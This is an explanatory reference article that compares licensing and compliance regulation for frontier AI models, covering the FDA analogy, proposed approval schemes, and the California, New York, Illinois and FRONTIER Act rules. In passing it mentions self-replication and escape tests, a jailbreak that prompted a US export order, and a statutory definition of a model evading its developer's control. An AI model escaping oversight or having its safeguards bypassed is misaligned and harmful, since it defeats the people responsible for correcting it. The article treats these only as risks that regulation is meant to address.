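# Regulation versus Licensing for Frontier AI Models: The Distinction, the FDA Analogy and the EU AI Act

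## What a licence is, and what it is not

Frontier AI regulation is the law and policy governing the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those built by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lawmakers, developers and scholars disagree about its basic form. Some want licensing, under which a company would need official approval before releasing such a model. Others want compliance regulation, under which the company decides when to release but must test the model, disclose the results, report accidents and answer for failures. Both approaches are older than AI. New medicines need approval before sale, while most other goods can be sold without it and the law deals with defective ones afterwards.

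In 2023 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus asked Congress for "an FDA-like regulatory regime for AI", referring to the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves new medicines. In October 2026 the Common Dreams opinion article *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts* urged Congress to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing until a public licensing system existed. US policy on paper points the other way. The June 2026 executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, in the Federal Register, rules out reading its section on frontier models as authority for mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting".

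Part of the disagreement is about terms. People still use "licensing" for anything from a registration form to a veto. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist and historian of the FDA, and Carson Ezell complained that the comparison with drug regulation had so far relied on "vague metaphors".

### Which models are in dispute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. The definition that companies accepted at the AI Seoul Summit in 2024 covers models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, though no single definition has won general agreement, according to *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026). This definition is hard to use in law because the benchmark changes as new models are released, so a developer cannot know in advance whether the law will cover its next model.

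Legislators have therefore set thresholds based on training computation, or compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Training adjusts a very large set of values, the model's parameters, using a very large body of data, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives a figure of about 1.9 × 10^20 operations for one Nvidia A100 chip running for a week. At that rate, a thousand chips would need about a year to reach 10^25 operations, the threshold above which the EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set its reporting threshold at 10^26.

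The case for using compute as the measure is mostly practical. Models trained with more compute tend to predict their data better, and better prediction tends to bring wider abilities, including dangerous ones. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model's abilities. Firms that rent out computing power can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. And because compute costs money, a high threshold does not affect small companies.

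Training compute is still a crude proxy for a model's abilities. Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that work done after the main training run can add as much ability as a fivefold to twentyfold increase in compute. A model can also gain ability when it is used, by making many attempts or reasoning for longer. In an illustration from Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a capability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass may take only 10^24 in a model that works this way. Ansari, Heim and Koessler, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) all recommend using training compute as an inexpensive first filter to pick out models for a closer look.

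A licensing rule needs a more accurate filter than a notification rule does, because a crude threshold does more harm under licensing. If a harmless model crosses the threshold, a notification rule only requires its developer to fill in a form, while a licensing rule bans the model until an official decides, which delays the developer by months.

### Permission, and permission that depends on tests

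The *Administrative Procedure Act*, which governs how US federal agencies act, defines "license" to include an agency's permit, certificate, approval, registration, charter, membership, exemption "or other form of permission" (5 U.S.C. 551(8)). These are all forms of permission, and the name on the document matters little. A registration works as a licence if the agency can refuse it, but is closer to a notification if the agency must accept it. The Act's definition of licensing also covers renewing, suspending, revoking and attaching conditions to a licence, so an agency keeps some control over the holder after granting one. The Act also lists the requirement of a licence as a "sanction", alongside fines and seizures.

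That definition covers a fishing permit as well as a nuclear reactor licence, and it does not require evidence. Approval regulation is narrower. Carpenter and Ezell define it as a regime in which a regulator requires a firm to run tests before taking a further step, such as releasing a product, and uses the data to decide whether the firm may take that step. Both the compulsory tests and the regulator's power to refuse are necessary. The EU requires conformity assessments before some high-risk AI systems go into use, but a requirement that must be met before market entry is not enough on its own to satisfy the definition.

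The approval requirement and the testing strengthen each other. The regulator can dictate how the tests are run because the firm cannot sell without its approval. The firm also tests more than it otherwise would, since the regulator usually sets a higher bar than the firm would set for itself. A firm with more products on the way has a further reason to behave well, because the same regulator will judge the next one. Carpenter and Ezell attribute most of the cost of such a regime to the experiments and much less to the agency's decision.

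A licence can be required for activities other than release. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approval regulation of frontier AI, would require developers to get a first authorisation before training begins, and other proposals would require a licence to operate large data centres. The questions and example below assume a licence is required for release, since most of the dispute is about that stage.

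### Rules that need no yes

Notification is a duty to tell an authority about a model, without having to wait for an answer. The EU AI Act imposes this duty on developers whose models pass its compute threshold. A disclosure duty goes further and requires the developer to publish information or give it to officials. In California, large developers have had to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026 (Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*).

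A testing duty requires the developer to look for dangers and perhaps to share the results, but the developer still decides whether to release the model. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, worked this way. In an independent audit, an outside body judges whether the developer complies with the law or its own safety framework. Illinois will require an audit every year, from 2028 at the earliest, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

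Other instruments can stop a model. An emergency order suspends or restricts a particular model after an authority finds a serious danger. Several bills in Congress would create such a power, but Tam reported in November 2026 that none had become law. Withdrawal takes a product off the market when people are already using it. Liability needs no regulator. An injured person sues, a court makes the developer pay, and that prospect is supposed to make developers careful. The article in Common Dreams objects that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all assume money can make up for the harm, and that no payment can make up for a catastrophe.

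A government can use several of these instruments at once. Drug regulators hold a veto, but they also inspect factories, collect reports of side effects and pull products from sale, and injured patients can still sue. The two camps on AI disagree about whether the other instruments are enough without the veto.

### Five questions

A rule's label can mislead, so the list below is a working test. It is this reference's own, based on the two definitions above, and does not appear in this form in the Act or in Carpenter and Ezell. Four of the questions concern the law as written, and the fifth concerns practice.

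1. *Must an authority say yes before release?* Under a licence, it must. Under notification, disclosure, testing or audit rules the developer may owe the authority a good deal of information, but it does not need a reply.

2. *What happens if the authority stays silent?* Where silence means no, an understaffed office can hold up a model indefinitely. Where silence means yes after a deadline, the same office lets models through unexamined. The US drug law of 1938 was of the second kind and gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse a new drug. A rule like that is a borderline case, a licence with a clock on it, because the developer needs only the absence of a no. The Administrative Procedure Act does at least count an agency's failure to act as a form of agency action, which gives a stranded applicant something to challenge.

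3. *Is release without a yes itself an offence?* A licensing law punishes unapproved release even if the model turns out to be harmless. A compliance law punishes the skipped test or the false report.

4. *Who has to prove what?* An applicant for a licence generally has to prove its eligibility to the agency's satisfaction, as USLegal's *Licensing by Administrative Agencies* explains. An authority that wants to pull a product has to make the case against it. When the evidence is good this hardly matters, since either procedure should reach the same answer. When nobody can show much either way, the burden of proof decides the outcome: the unlicensed model stays in the laboratory and the released one stays on sale. Carpenter and Ezell find no well-established indicators of catastrophic risk from AI, so for frontier models this may be the most important question of the five.

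5. *Could a developer refuse or ignore the authority and still release?* If it could not, the arrangement is a de facto licence, whatever the statute book contains. Adam Conner, in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), applies this description to the US review of new models, which is voluntary on paper. The question is harder to answer than the others. A developer that complies leaves no evidence of what would have happened had it refused, so an observer has to look for a refusal and its consequences, or for a threat credible enough to explain why nobody refuses.

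A rule is a licence in the full sense if the answers to the first and third questions are yes. The answers to the second and fourth show how strict the rule is.

### One model under three rules

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. Proper testing takes three weeks. The model's one serious flaw is that, with a little coaxing, it helps novices break into hospital computer systems. If nobody catches the flaw earlier, it comes to light after three weeks of public use. The approval rule gives the authority 90 days to decide, which is a realistic length. A draft of the 2026 US order would have allowed the government up to 90 days with a new model, though access would have been voluntary and the government would have had no veto. The signed version cut this to 30 days, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

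| Date | Approval within 90 days | Duty to test and disclose | Power to withdraw only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Testing starts; release would be an offence | Testing starts | Company releases the model |
| 22 March | Company applies with its test results | Company publishes its results and releases | Flaw comes to light |
| 5 April | Review continues | Model in use | Authority has its evidence and orders withdrawal |
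| 12 April | Review continues | Flaw comes to light; company must report it | Model off the market |
| 20 June | Last day for a decision; release if the answer is yes | Outcome depends on any separate power to stop the model | Model off the market until the company fixes it |
| 11 July | Flaw comes to light, if the review missed it | | |

The dates apply if the company's tests miss the flaw. If the tests find it, the rules differ more sharply. Under the approval rule, the authority sees the result and can refuse approval until the company has fixed the problem. Under the duty to test and disclose, the company has to publish an embarrassing finding and face pressure from customers, journalists and the threat of lawsuits, but it may legally release the model anyway unless the rule also forbids releasing a model with such a flaw. Under the power to withdraw, nobody is required to test for the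 flaw in the first place.

If the tests do miss it, the 90 days buy safety only when the authority's own examiners find what the company's did not. Otherwise the public meets the same flaw in July that it would have met in April. And if the model had no flaw in the first place, the approval rule has cost its users 90 days and gained them nothing they could notice. (In practice the company would probably test for longer than three weeks if it knew that an examiner was waiting, which adds both to the delay and to the chance of a catch.)

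The withdrawal order of 5 April works if the company runs the model on its own servers. But if the company has published the weights, the file of parameters that lets anyone run the model, no order to the company can recall the copies in circulation.

### The same choice in telecommunications and medicine

Outside AI, legislators have moved both towards and away from licensing. The European Union's *Directive 2002/20/EC* (2002) replaced individual licences for telephone and data networks with a general authorisation, a single set of conditions for every operator. A national regulator could require a company to notify it, but the company could start work as soon as it had done so, without waiting for an explicit decision. This changed the answer to the first of the five questions from yes to no. Permission was still required where one company's use shuts out another's, and EU Monitor's *Directive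 2002/20* describes a special scheme for radio frequencies and telephone numbers. The directive lapsed in December 2020, but its successor, the European Electronic Communications Code, keeps the general authorisation, and Denmark and France do not require notification, according to lecture slides from Queen Mary University of London.

American drug law moved in the opposite direction. It began in 1906 with a power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale, and added review before sale only in the 1930s, after advances in pharmacology and a series of crises. The difference in potential harm partly explains the two paths. A bad telephone company mostly hurts its own customers, who can leave it. Advocates of licensing think a bad frontier model would be more like a bad drug, and some think it would be much worse.

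## The case for approval before release

On 16 May 2023, a US Senate subcommittee asked three witnesses how Congress should regulate AI, and two of them favoured licensing. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), a rush record of the hearing, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. When Senator John Kennedy pressed him for specifics, Altman proposed three measures. A new agency would license the most capable models and could revoke the licence. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as whether it could copy itself and escape onto the internet. Independent experts, as well as the company and the agency, would audit the results.

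Gary Marcus wanted an FDA-like regime that began with a review before any product reached a hundred million people, because "somebody has to have their eyeballs on it". The developer would have to make a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its intended use, and persuade outside scientists that the benefits outweighed the harms. Marcus also wanted an agency that could recall products after release. A month later, in written answers to the senators, he added that the companies should pay for inspections (Marcus (2023), *Replies to Senate Queries*). The third witness, Christina Montgomery of IBM, preferred rules on particular uses of AI. She saw no need for a new agency, though she accepted that some tools might need a licence.

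Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that licensing was for much more powerful future systems, not for "what these models are capable of today". On that reasoning, his support should have grown as the models improved. But by June 2026 he was urging lawmakers to reject approval before release and fund testing by the Commerce Department instead, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing*. Later that month, the US government made OpenAI clear each early customer for its GPT-5.6 model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told staff this was "not our preferred long term model". The company then said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Calls Government AI Vetting 'Voluntary' Then Says It Shouldn't Exist*. Altman had advised Congress before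 this episode, so irritation with it cannot explain his change of position. Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman* that in September he said OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress, but this is a promise the company makes to itself and can withdraw.

### From irreversible harm to a required yes

Others have since argued for approval more carefully than Altman did. Their argument starts with harm that nobody can undo, for which any remedy after release would come too late. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, gives bioweapons and sophisticated cyberattacks as examples. Cole Salvador's *Certified Safe* adds the danger of theft, since someone who steals a model's weights avoids the hundreds of millions of dollars it cost to train. The weights can be stolen as soon as they exist, even before release, so Salvador wants a first approval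 before training.

Salvador gives three reasons why lawsuits are not an adequate substitute for regulation. An injured person usually has to prove negligence, which is hard when nobody understands the models well. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the company before it had paid everyone. And a company that follows the industry's usual practice is unlikely to lose in court, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it little reason to develop better safeguards.

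The argument from irreversible harm covers only models that could contribute to a catastrophe, however few people use them. It does not cover a chatbot that gives bad tax advice, because the company can withdraw the chatbot and compensate the people who followed the advice. Marcus's version of the case rests on the number of users, so it would cover popular but fairly harmless products. The argument from irreversible harm is narrower and easier to defend.

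At present, developers usually decide for themselves whether a model is safe enough to release. Salvador thinks they are badly placed to make that decision alone, because they collect most of the rewards while everyone bears the risk, and because competition favours whoever releases first. Salvador cites a 2024 *Washington Post* report that OpenAI had pressed its safety team to rush its tests to meet a launch date. Developers also know far more about their models than any official does. As a remedy, *Safe before sale* (2023), a discussion paper from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, proposes a compulsory approval process that shifts the burden of proof to the developer.

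Approval before release shifts the burden of proof from the regulator to the developer. Where the evidence is thin, as it is for frontier models, that shift can decide whether a model is released at all. In a recall the burden stays with the regulator, so Salvador goes too far at one point in calling any regulator with the power to order recalls "an approval regulator in all but name". If recall powers had the same effect as approval, there would be little reason to accept the delays of approval.

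Another argument for licensing is deterrence. A rich company can treat a fine as a cost of doing business, but it cannot operate without a licence. Senator Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power at the 2023 hearing and asked whether a developer would not try harder "if you could actually be taken out of business" (Hendrix). Salvador adds that AI developers would need to keep the regulator's trust. Rivals overtake a frontier model within about a year, so a developer whose next model is delayed by a few months may lose its place at the frontier. Salvador therefore expects developers to attempt evasion only in extraordinary circumstances.

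Salvador acknowledges that the record in other industries is less reassuring. Volkswagen fitted 11 million diesel vehicles with devices that cut emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. Boeing concealed what it knew about unsafe systems while the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was certifying the 737 MAX. Salvador suggests that Boeing had less to fear because aircraft makers seldom need approval for a new design. That explanation does not fit Volkswagen, which frequently releases new cars. Salvador also accepts that the temptation to cheat will grow as AI becomes more valuable, so the deterrent may weaken as the stakes rise.

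Finally, a company that needs approval has to run safety tests before it can sell anything, which produces evidence that nobody would otherwise gather. In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company shipped 633 crates of a liquid medicine for strep throat after its laboratory had checked the flavour, appearance and fragrance. The first toxicity test came about a month later, after doctors had reported deaths, and it found a poison used in antifreeze. More than 100 people died.

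AI developers are not as careless as Massengill was. Altman told the senators that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing GPT-4 before its release. The gain from approval would therefore be smaller. An outsider would check the tests, and a regulator that had examined every company's models could compare them and develop tests that no developer had seen. A law that made testing and disclosure compulsory could achieve much of this without giving the regulator a veto. The need for evidence does not justify approval by itself, so the case also depends on the burden of proof and the threat of exclusion.

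Advocates gained another argument on 12 June 2026, when the US government issued an export control order that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. Sexton points out that the order was not based on a systematic evaluation. Another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and had told officials about it. Sexton doubts that the government would have treated OpenAI the same way over a model of similar ability. On this view Washington already has a veto, and Congress can only choose whether to attach rules to it. That is a good answer to people who want to keep the present arrangement, but it does not answer those who would abolish the improvised veto as well.

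### Salvador's scheme, stage by stage

*Certified Safe* contains the most detailed of these plans. Salvador imagines a Federal AI Administration that mostly follows the FAA's procedure for certifying new aircraft designs. The process has five phases, and a developer needs the agency's agreement to move from one to the next.

In the first phase, while the developer is still planning, it talks informally with the agency and reports how much computation it intends to use. Projects below 10^26 operations normally leave the process then, although the agency can keep a smaller one in if its design is unusual. Salvador took the threshold from the 2023 executive order, when no known model had reached it.

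Above the threshold, a developer needs permission to start training. Its application must include a full description of the model and its data, a timetable, forecasts of what the model will be able to do at set points during training, the safety measures, and the security of the data centres. A board of independent machine-learning experts and agency inspectors examines the application, especially the forecasts, and will probably refuse permission if it cannot verify the reasoning behind them. The developer has good reason to forecast honestly, because it must pay for unnecessary security if it overestimates the model's abilities, and the board may halt training partway through if it underestimates them.

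During training the developer tests checkpoints, which are saved intermediate versions of the model, and compares the results with its forecasts. If the results fall outside the agreed range, it has to revise the forecasts and may have to tighten security. The board can also order a pause. Salvador's example is a model that already matches the best in the world a third of the way through its training. Meanwhile, to prepare for the final decision, the agency leads the writing of the certification basis, a list of everything the model must satisfy before release, and the developer leads on a plan of experiments to show whether the model satisfies each item.

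Then the developer runs the experiments and submits the results, with an argument for each item on the list. The agency has complete access to the model, including its weights. It repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones, and can add its own. If an item remains unproven, the board may ask for more evidence or rule that the model cannot pass as it stands. After such a ruling, the developer can change the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or ask for a narrower release to which the unmet requirement does not apply. For instance, a model for a company's own trusted staff might face fewer requirements on bias. Once the board is satisfied, the agency issues a deployment card that states how the developer may release the model, and any other form of release is illegal.

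After release, the agency and the developer keep testing the model with the newest methods for drawing out hidden abilities. The developer reports incidents and near misses. Inspectors visit, and the agency can impose fines or suspend or revoke the certificate. The certificate needs no regular renewal. A developer can retrain a model to fix a safety flaw while customers continue to use it, as long as the developer notifies the agency.

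Under Salvador's proposal, the agency and the developer agree on a schedule, and a developer that misses a milestone may have to wait longer for its certificate, but Salvador gives no rule for what happens when the agency is late. The threshold would also become outdated. Salvador cites a projection that the cost of training a model as capable as one at the threshold would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028. The agency would then have many more applicants if it adjusted the threshold to keep covering models that capable, and would miss dangerous models if it did not. Salvador suggests tiers, with light duties at the bottom and full certification at the top.

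Salvador's plan also assumes that each developer will release a new generation of models every year or two, so that a small staff can give each project close attention. By August 2026, Sexton was describing frontier releases as months apart.

### Two looser proposals

The Ada Lovelace Institute based its proposal on interviews with 20 experts and a literature review. It modeled the proposal on the FDA's handling of the riskiest class of medical devices, though whether medicine is a sound comparison is disputed. Unlike Salvador, the institute would only require developers to notify regulators of large training runs. Developers would need approval to put a model on the market, and their applications would include audits by outside firms. Regulators in critical areas would also have to approve products built on the model, since a model acceptable for drafting letters may not be acceptable for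 diagnosing patients. If serious harm came to light later, developers and the websites that host models would have to restrict or withdraw them.

Sexton's plan covers only the United States and has two versions, each with a different reviewer. In one, the reviewer is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that already tests models developers volunteer. As a government body, it can use classified information and work closely with the officials who handle export controls. But agencies can be slow, and a White House that controls the reviewer could block a model for reasons unrelated to safety. In the other version, the reviewers are independent verification organisations, a new kind of private auditor that the government would license and developers would pay. These auditors might move faster and be less exposed to political pressure, but they would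 depend on the companies they judge, which could lead them to approve models without proper scrutiny. Sexton notes that the bills now before Congress that provide for these auditors don't require anyone to decide whether to block a model before its release.

Sexton says vetting must be mandatory, holistic, iterative, transparent and pro-competitive, whoever does it. "Holistic" means an independent answer to whether a model is safe to release overall, and "iterative" means that checks continue during development and after launch. A longer list in the memo includes giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure new models first, and making decisions to block a model temporary and reversible where possible. Sexton denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, arguing that it already has one. But under the memo's proposal a developer may not release a model that fails its review,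 which makes the review a licensing requirement.

| Proposal | Models covered | Who decides, and when | Left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Certified Safe* | Those above 10^26 training operations, plus unusual smaller ones | A new federal agency, before training and again before release | The items a model must satisfy |
| Ada Lovelace Institute | The most capable foundation models, with GPT-4 as the example | A regulator, before the model goes on the market | The definition of the approval gate |
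| Sexton | Frontier models, by training volume and capability | CAISI or licensed private auditors, before public release | Both thresholds, and the test for "safe to release" |

All three would need money. CAISI has a budget of about $15 million, and Sexton wants at least $100 million a year. Britain's aviation regulator has revenue of £140 million and more than 1,000 staff, and the Ada Lovelace Institute argues that an EU agency for AI would need much more than that.

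### The missing standard

The most serious objection to approval, given in the last column of the table, is that a regulator needs to know what would justify a yes. In June 2026, Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House staff member who had contributed to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, said of the government's new review process that "nobody knows what the requirements are to get licensed", including the officials in charge. The essay accepts that the catastrophic risks are real, but it predicted that without a standard, officials would refuse every request for a general release. The government did eventually lift its restrictions on Fable 5. But according to Sexton, it did not explain why or what had made the model safe, so the decision did not show the next applicant what was required.

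Aviation and spaceflight have safety standards that engineers can check by test or calculation. An aircraft's emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and the expected number of casualties from certain hazards of a commercial space launch may not exceed 0.0001. Salvador calls the lack of a comparable list for AI "perhaps the most threatening of all challenges" to approval, and does not offer one. Experts usually draw up such a list by threat modelling, in which they identify every way a system could cause harm and write a requirement to prevent each one. With a technology this new, they may miss some of the ways, and several small failures may combine in a way that no single requirement covers.

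Proponents have several replies. Salvador argues that regulators can begin with broad principles and make them more precise as they gain experience. Even aviation rules are never complete, and the FAA added 32 special conditions for the Airbus A380. Regulators also do not need to put a number on every risk. They could require developers to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable and to keep what remains below a level that everyone would call unacceptable. Marcus's safety case does not depend on a finished checklist, because qualified reviewers judge whether the developer's argument is good enough. Sexton concedes that calling a model safe is "an assessment, not a scientific fact", and relies on checks after release to correct mistakes.

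Salvador's own conclusion is more cautious than these replies suggest. *Certified Safe* lists writing release conditions and improving tests as urgent work that must be done before approval can succeed. The paper therefore supports preparing a licensing system, but supports introducing one only if that work is done first.

A committed advocate can argue that the missing standard is itself a reason to withhold approval, because a company that cannot show that a potentially catastrophic product is safe should not sell it. This follows from placing the burden of proof on the developer. But until someone works out how a developer could show that a model is safe, a law built on that principle would in effect ban the most capable models, and its supporters would have to defend it as a ban. Once regulators have reliable tests, a legislature could simply make it an offence to release a model that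 fails them. Advocates of approval would then have to show that requiring official approval as well adds enough to justify the delay.

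## The case for testing, disclosure and audits, with a power to stop a model

A government can regulate frontier models even if nobody can yet specify what a model must do to earn approval. It can let developers decide when to release their models, set rules they must follow, and keep the power to halt a particular model that proves dangerous. California, New York and Illinois have enacted such rules, and the EU imposes similar duties. Several bills in Congress would add the power to halt a model, which the federal government improvised from export controls in June 2026.

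### Why not ask for approval yet

One reason is that there is no agreed standard for a model to meet. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on California's law, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait may leave the public exposed. A disclosure law eases the dilemma because it can operate before anyone agrees on a pass mark. The companies, which employ much of the expertise, design their own precautions and publish the evidence for them, and officials check that evidence. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first set out this method under the name "trust but verify". John Bailey similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, that compulsory transparency is the right place to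 start with a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

Disclosure and audits also produce the knowledge that a later standard would need. An approval agency learns mostly from tests that developers run before release. Incident reports come from real use, where people try things no tester thought of, and an auditor who returns every year can see whether a company follows its own procedures when a launch is close. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* attributes California's choice to a belief that disclosure will build the information future policy will need. That belief may prove wrong, because companies can redact trade secrets and details of their safeguards and so publish long documents that contain little evidence. Someone in government also has to read what they publish.

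The third reason is that most releases need no delay. An approval rule delays every model to catch the few dangerous ones, which an emergency order avoids by delaying only the model it names. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat who co-wrote the main House bill, promised to protect the public from catastrophe "without slowing the innovation that keeps America competitive". The drawback is that the government then has to find the dangerous model itself.

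The approach also has more support than licensing. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said in September that large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed the state laws as the basis of a national standard, a process it calls "reverse federalism". Support from the companies makes a law easier to pass, but it is weak evidence that the law is strict enough.

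### California, New York and Illinois

California's legislators first passed a more forceful bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the later state bills partly to the controversy over SB 1047, and finds that they put more weight on transparency and less on liability. Critics had objected that SB 1047's threshold could go out of date, catching routine models and missing small, efficient ones with dangerous abilities.

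Newsom signed its successor, SB 53, in September 2025, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and reserves its heavier duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes the same approach but gives developers less time to report incidents.

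In mid-2026 Illinois enacted SB 315, which was modeled on the two earlier laws (KPMG, *State AI Safety Laws*, 2026). MultiState finds that the three laws have nearly identical definitions, duties and enforcement, except that Illinois requires an audit. Advocates had pushed unsuccessfully for audits in California and New York too.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
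| Who is covered | Developers above 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Large developers, on much the same definition | Large developers, on much the same definition |
| Before or at release | Published framework; transparency report for each new model | Published framework and safety information | Published framework and safety information |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Required |
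| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 2028 at the earliest |
| Penalties | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations | Similar enforcement to the other two |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Enacted mid-2026 |

The audit may matter outside Illinois. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard, which would make the states' rules national without an act of Congress.

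Under all three laws, the developer writes the framework it must obey. This is a weakness, because a company that sets itself weak requirements can meet them every year, and an auditor who checks compliance will correctly report that it did. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and more than a dozen other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders about this problem. They asked for binding safety standards set by the government, not the companies, and for independent evaluation of models before deployment. They did not ask for a licence by name, but a binding standard with an evaluation before release comes close to one, and becomes one if a failed evaluation blocks the release.

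### The FRONTIER Act, section by section

Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. The bill grew out of their broader June draft, the Great American AI Act, whose rules for frontier developers borrowed heavily from the California and New York laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The details below come from the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office.

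Section 2 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and sorts developers into three tiers by how much they and their affiliates earned and spent over the previous 36 months. The duties are cumulative under Section 6, so a developer in the top tier must meet every duty in the table.

| Tier | Money test (both parts) | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
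| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report before or at release; critical incidents reported within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million; at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Published framework; yearly compliance audit; registration; summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion; at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

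A developer enters a tier only if it meets both the spending and the revenue thresholds, so the bill can leave out a leading developer. A laboratory that spent $20 billion in three years but took in only $4 billion would not need a verifier, even if it were training the most capable model in the world.

Section 2 also defines catastrophic risk, with much the same casualty and damage figures as California's law. The incident must involve a model that does one of three things: gives help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, nuclear, radiological or cyber weapon; evades its developer's or user's control; or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

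Section 3 puts a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, in charge of writing the rules. Within 180 days of enactment, this official must set minimum requirements for frameworks, which partly answers the complaint that companies write their own. The Under Secretary may raise the thresholds for computation and money but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a fixed or rising threshold will tend to cover fewer of the models able to do serious harm.

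Section 4 contains the duties that the states pioneered. A developer must publish a report on each new frontier model, including the results of its risk assessments, by the time of release. A large developer must hire an auditor in whom it has no financial interest, and may not make the fee depend on the findings. Breaking this section carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation.

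Section 5 creates the verifiers, which the bill calls independent verification organisations. The auditor under Section 4 checks whether a developer follows its framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the developer's safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier has access to unredacted records, staff and systems, covers models used inside the company as well as released ones, and reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at least every six months. If the verifier recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do, and the verifier then has seven days to judge whether that is adequate.

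The bill does not clearly require developers to make the corrections. The Under Secretary must write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might fill the gap, but the statutory penalties apply to developers that fail to hire, admit or answer a verifier. If the verifier decides that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. If a model falls short but does not pose such a risk, the consequences are a bad report, a published summary and any resulting damage to the developer's reputation.

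Section 7 requires the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, to study the verification market every year, including how independent the verifiers are from the industry.

Section 8 lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use on finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and lasts at most 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days, and can be renewed only on a new finding. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance can bring ten years in prison.

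Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March, which binds the company at once. The company has until 11 March to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request, so by 10 April at the latest. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless a final order has replaced it. A final order issued on 14 April would run to 13 July. If the company requests a hearing on the first day, the Secretary must decide by 31 March, and the provisional order lapses a week later.

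At the hearing, the Secretary has to show that adequate evidence supports the order, whereas under a licence the company has to make the case for its model. The Secretary's burden is lighter than it sounds, because the Secretary also makes the decision and either conducts the hearing or picks the officer who does. No court may review a provisional order before a final one replaces it, except on a claim that the law is unconstitutional. The federal district court in Washington can then overturn the final order only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful, which is a deferential test. A company with a good case could therefore lose about six weeks before any judge heard it.

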